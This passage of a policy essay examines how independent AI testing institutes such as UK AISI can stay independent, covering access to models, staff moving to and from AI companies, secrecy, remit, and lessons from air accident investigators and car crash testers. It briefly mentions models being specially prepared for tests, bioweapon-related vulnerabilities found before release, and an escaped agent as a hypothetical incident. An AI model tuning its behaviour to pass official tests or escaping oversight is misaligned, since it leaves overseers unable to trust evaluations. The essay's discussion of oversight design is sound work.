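Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that trust has given UK AISI access that a legal demand might not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, found that no other independent body had matched this level of access before release, though it also warned of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The access has had a concrete benefit, because companies have fixed problems that UK AISI found. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. That article is quite favourable to the voluntary model, and its author held a Google-funded policy fellowship.

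The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* concludes that UK AISI should become an independent arm's-length body but not a regulator, because regulatory powers would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. This concern has some merit, because a law cannot easily make a company's engineers disclose problems that nobody asked about.

But nobody can yet compare voluntary and compulsory access fairly, because the Commission has not announced any evaluations under its compulsory powers. On paper those powers go further than UK AISI's access, since the Commission can demand a model's weights. Governments can also give testing and compulsion to different bodies. In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. UK AISI could then keep working with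 developers by agreement, and the regulator would step in only if a developer refused. Some companies might become more guarded if refusing had consequences, but that risk seems worth taking because companies can currently decline to show a model.

Developers have started to offer private evaluators deeper access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. Disputes over what these evaluators may publish began almost immediately. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers still largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. If private evaluators get better access on these terms, public institutes may feel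 pressure to accept similar ones.

### Staff who come from AI companies, and go back

According to *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint, UK AISI's technical staff come from universities, safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. CEPA says that hiring from AI laboratories has helped build the companies' trust. People also move from the institute into industry. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco.

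Someone who expects to apply to Anthropic next year may hesitate to write a harsh report on its model. But working at an AI lab can also make people more worried about the technology. Mint reports that UK AISI's staff share their fears in private and that many want more government intervention. This evidence is secondhand, but it suggests that people who used to work at an AI lab may not be lenient towards it.

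The existing rules deal with money and past jobs better than with hopes:

- **United States.** A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, generally bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules also usually keep new officials away from specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency gives permission.
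- **Britain.** Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and under the Business Appointment Rules some need approval for an outside job for up to two years after leaving.
- **European Union.** Officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it conflicts with the EU's interests.

None of these rules would stop a tester from hoping for a job offer. They are also hard to apply when companies lend employees to an institute, as the British government planned in 2023, because those employees still have jobs to return to. An institute could keep them from testing models made by their own company or its close competitors.

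A general ban on hiring from industry would do more harm than good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment, estimates that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation at non-profits and government institutes. It would be more practical for institutes to publish how many of their staff hold shares in developers or recently worked for them, and to name the senior ones. Institutes could also offer testers careers outside the companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) lists staff exchanges between UK AISI and the EU AI Office as one option, and at least one specialist has already moved from UK AISI to the EU office.

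### What testers keep secret

Testers keep parts of an evaluation secret from attackers and from developers, who could prepare a model for a test if they knew its questions. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* explains that UK AISI keeps some methods confidential to prevent this. Companies also have secrets to protect, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists theft of intellectual property and tampering with models among the risks of giving outsiders access.

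These reasons justify withholding details more than withholding whole results. In January 2026 Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed performance evaluations of named models. UK AISI had also published results for 22 anonymous models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3%. Ministers can learn from anonymous figures that every developer has a problem, but a bank or hospital cannot use them to choose a model.

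*Frontier AI Auditing* describes public reporting on government-led assessments as uncommon and limited. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates UK AISI's accountability as adequate because its reports and open-source testing software provide more transparency than any voluntary regime. Both can be right, since most other testers publish very little. UK AISI has also become more transparent since January, publishing detailed reports on Kimi K3 and the Astra models.

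The Zero Energy report is a fairly good example of what to publish. Institutes could add how long they had the AI model, what kind of access they had and whether the developer could ask for changes to the text. They could also list every evaluation they complete, even when the results must wait. Outsiders would then know how many results were missing and could spot unusually long delays.

American policy has moved towards more secrecy, but a test can stay secret even if some of the rules around it are public. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive powerful models early. Publishing them would give an attacker almost no useful information.

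Secrecy also makes other forms of interference harder to detect. UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. Such agreements help keep dangerous information secret, but an employee who thought a minister or company had suppressed a finding would need a safe way to report it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. One solution would be to let testers take such concerns to a small group of security-cleared MPs.

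### National security testing or a broader remit

Governments have given their institutes different subjects. Britain and the United States now concentrate on security, while Singapore tests the products people use and Japan has worked on healthcare and robotics. The EU AI Office's duties range from copyright to loss of control over AI. Critics have attacked narrow remits since the beginning. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee called the British government's fears about existential risk exaggerated and wanted more attention to nearer-term risks, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. UK AISI's narrower 2025 remit covers some of the risks the committee named, including cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material.

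The best argument for concentrating on national security is that these tests need classified knowledge that only a state has, whereas a university can test whether a model treats women's job applications unfairly. The harm from a weapon could also be enormous and irreversible, so a warning before a model's release is especially valuable. Few testers have these skills, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn UK AISI against overstretching them. Araujo and colleagues add that existing agencies are better placed to deal with AI's effects on their own sectors, and that frontier models change quickly enough to need a dedicated body.

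The case for a broader remit rests on harms that are already happening. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises a recent report by parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which found that AI can reproduce bias in its training data and expose personal information. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them, so they cannot challenge it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also cites a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to fighting, and research on mental health. These harms affect many more people than AI-assisted weapons attacks have so far.

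A broad remit would also require different tests. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company could use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that only the second use may need an independent evaluation. A laboratory test of the model alone would not show how a recruiter uses its scores, or whether rejected applicants can appeal. Applicants could contribute more to an evaluation of a hiring tool than people affected by nerve agents could to a test on those. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that Britain's change from "safety" to "security" made it harder for the public to contest how AI is used.

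Much of this dispute is about who should do the work. The human rights committee wants a new AI regulator, which could deal with bias and remedies without taking staff away from UK AISI. That is probably the best way to divide the work in a country with few people who can test frontier models, as long as another body takes on what the institute leaves out. No other body took on bias when Britain dropped it from its institute's remit.

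What a tester works on also affects its independence. A tester that works only on national security will rely on intelligence agencies and adopt some of their secrecy. One with a broad remit has to make judgements about fairness and speech that politicians care about, and the American institute's work on discrimination made it easy to attack after a change of government. Either kind would better protect its independence if it published its priorities and the reasons for them, a step Araujo and colleagues recommended in 2024.

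### Air accident investigators and crash testers

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) shows that a public body can be independent while remaining part of a government department. It belongs to the Department for Transport, but its investigators may not seek or take instructions from anyone about an investigation. This rule comes from EU Regulation 996/2010, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Investigators also have a legal right to examine wreckage, take records and question witnesses. Their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the law limits the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes.

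The regulation also requires the AAIB to publish its final report, if possible within 12 months of the accident. An organisation that receives a safety recommendation must explain within 90 days what it has done or plans to do in response, or why it will do nothing.

Parliament could give UK AISI most of these protections without moving it out of the Cabinet Office:

| AAIB's protection | Would it carry over to AI testing? |
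|---|---|
| No instructions during an investigation | Yes, if a law also let the institute choose what to test |
| Right to demand evidence | Partly; many developers and models are abroad |
| Duty to publish | Yes, with a much shorter deadline and security exceptions |
| Duty to answer recommendations | Yes, for developers that do business in Britain |
| Protection for sensitive evidence | Yes, though harder where the evidence reveals a crime or an urgent threat |

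A 12-month deadline would be too long, since a developer may replace a model within a few months. The ban on instructions would be harder to copy in the United States, where the Supreme Court has recently strengthened the president's control over executive agencies. The AAIB mainly investigates accidents, so its rules fit an incident such as an escaped agent better than a routine test before release.

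Powers to obtain evidence work in aviation partly because countries agreed on them. Under the Chicago Convention's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built it can send representatives. Britain can therefore investigate an American aircraft that crashes there without relying on the manufacturer's goodwill. AI has no equivalent agreement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which could include a similar right to investigate.

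The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which crash-tests new cars and rates their safety, has a simpler solution to the problem of access. It normally gets the cars from dealers, as a customer would, so a manufacturer cannot prevent a test by refusing to lend a car and cannot easily supply a specially prepared one. NHTSA's independence from carmakers comes largely from this arrangement. Federal law also requires manufacturers to show the ratings on new cars' window stickers. NHTSA is less independent of the government, since it belongs to the Transportation Department and the president chooses its head.

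A testing institute can also buy ordinary access to a released model. It should sometimes do so under another name, to check that the developer supplied the same model for official tests. The institute would still need early access, because any warning from these checks would come after release. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits on a public version can prevent testers from repeating runs often enough to get reliable statistics.

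A tester has fewer rights when it buys access to a model than when it buys a car. NHTSA can crash a car it owns, but an AI company can close the account of a customer who attacks its safeguards. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them. A short law could stop companies from closing a public institute's account, or suing it for breaking the terms of service, during an authorised test. Companies could then no longer stop the institute from testing models the public can already buy, though it would still need voluntary or compulsory access to unreleased ones.
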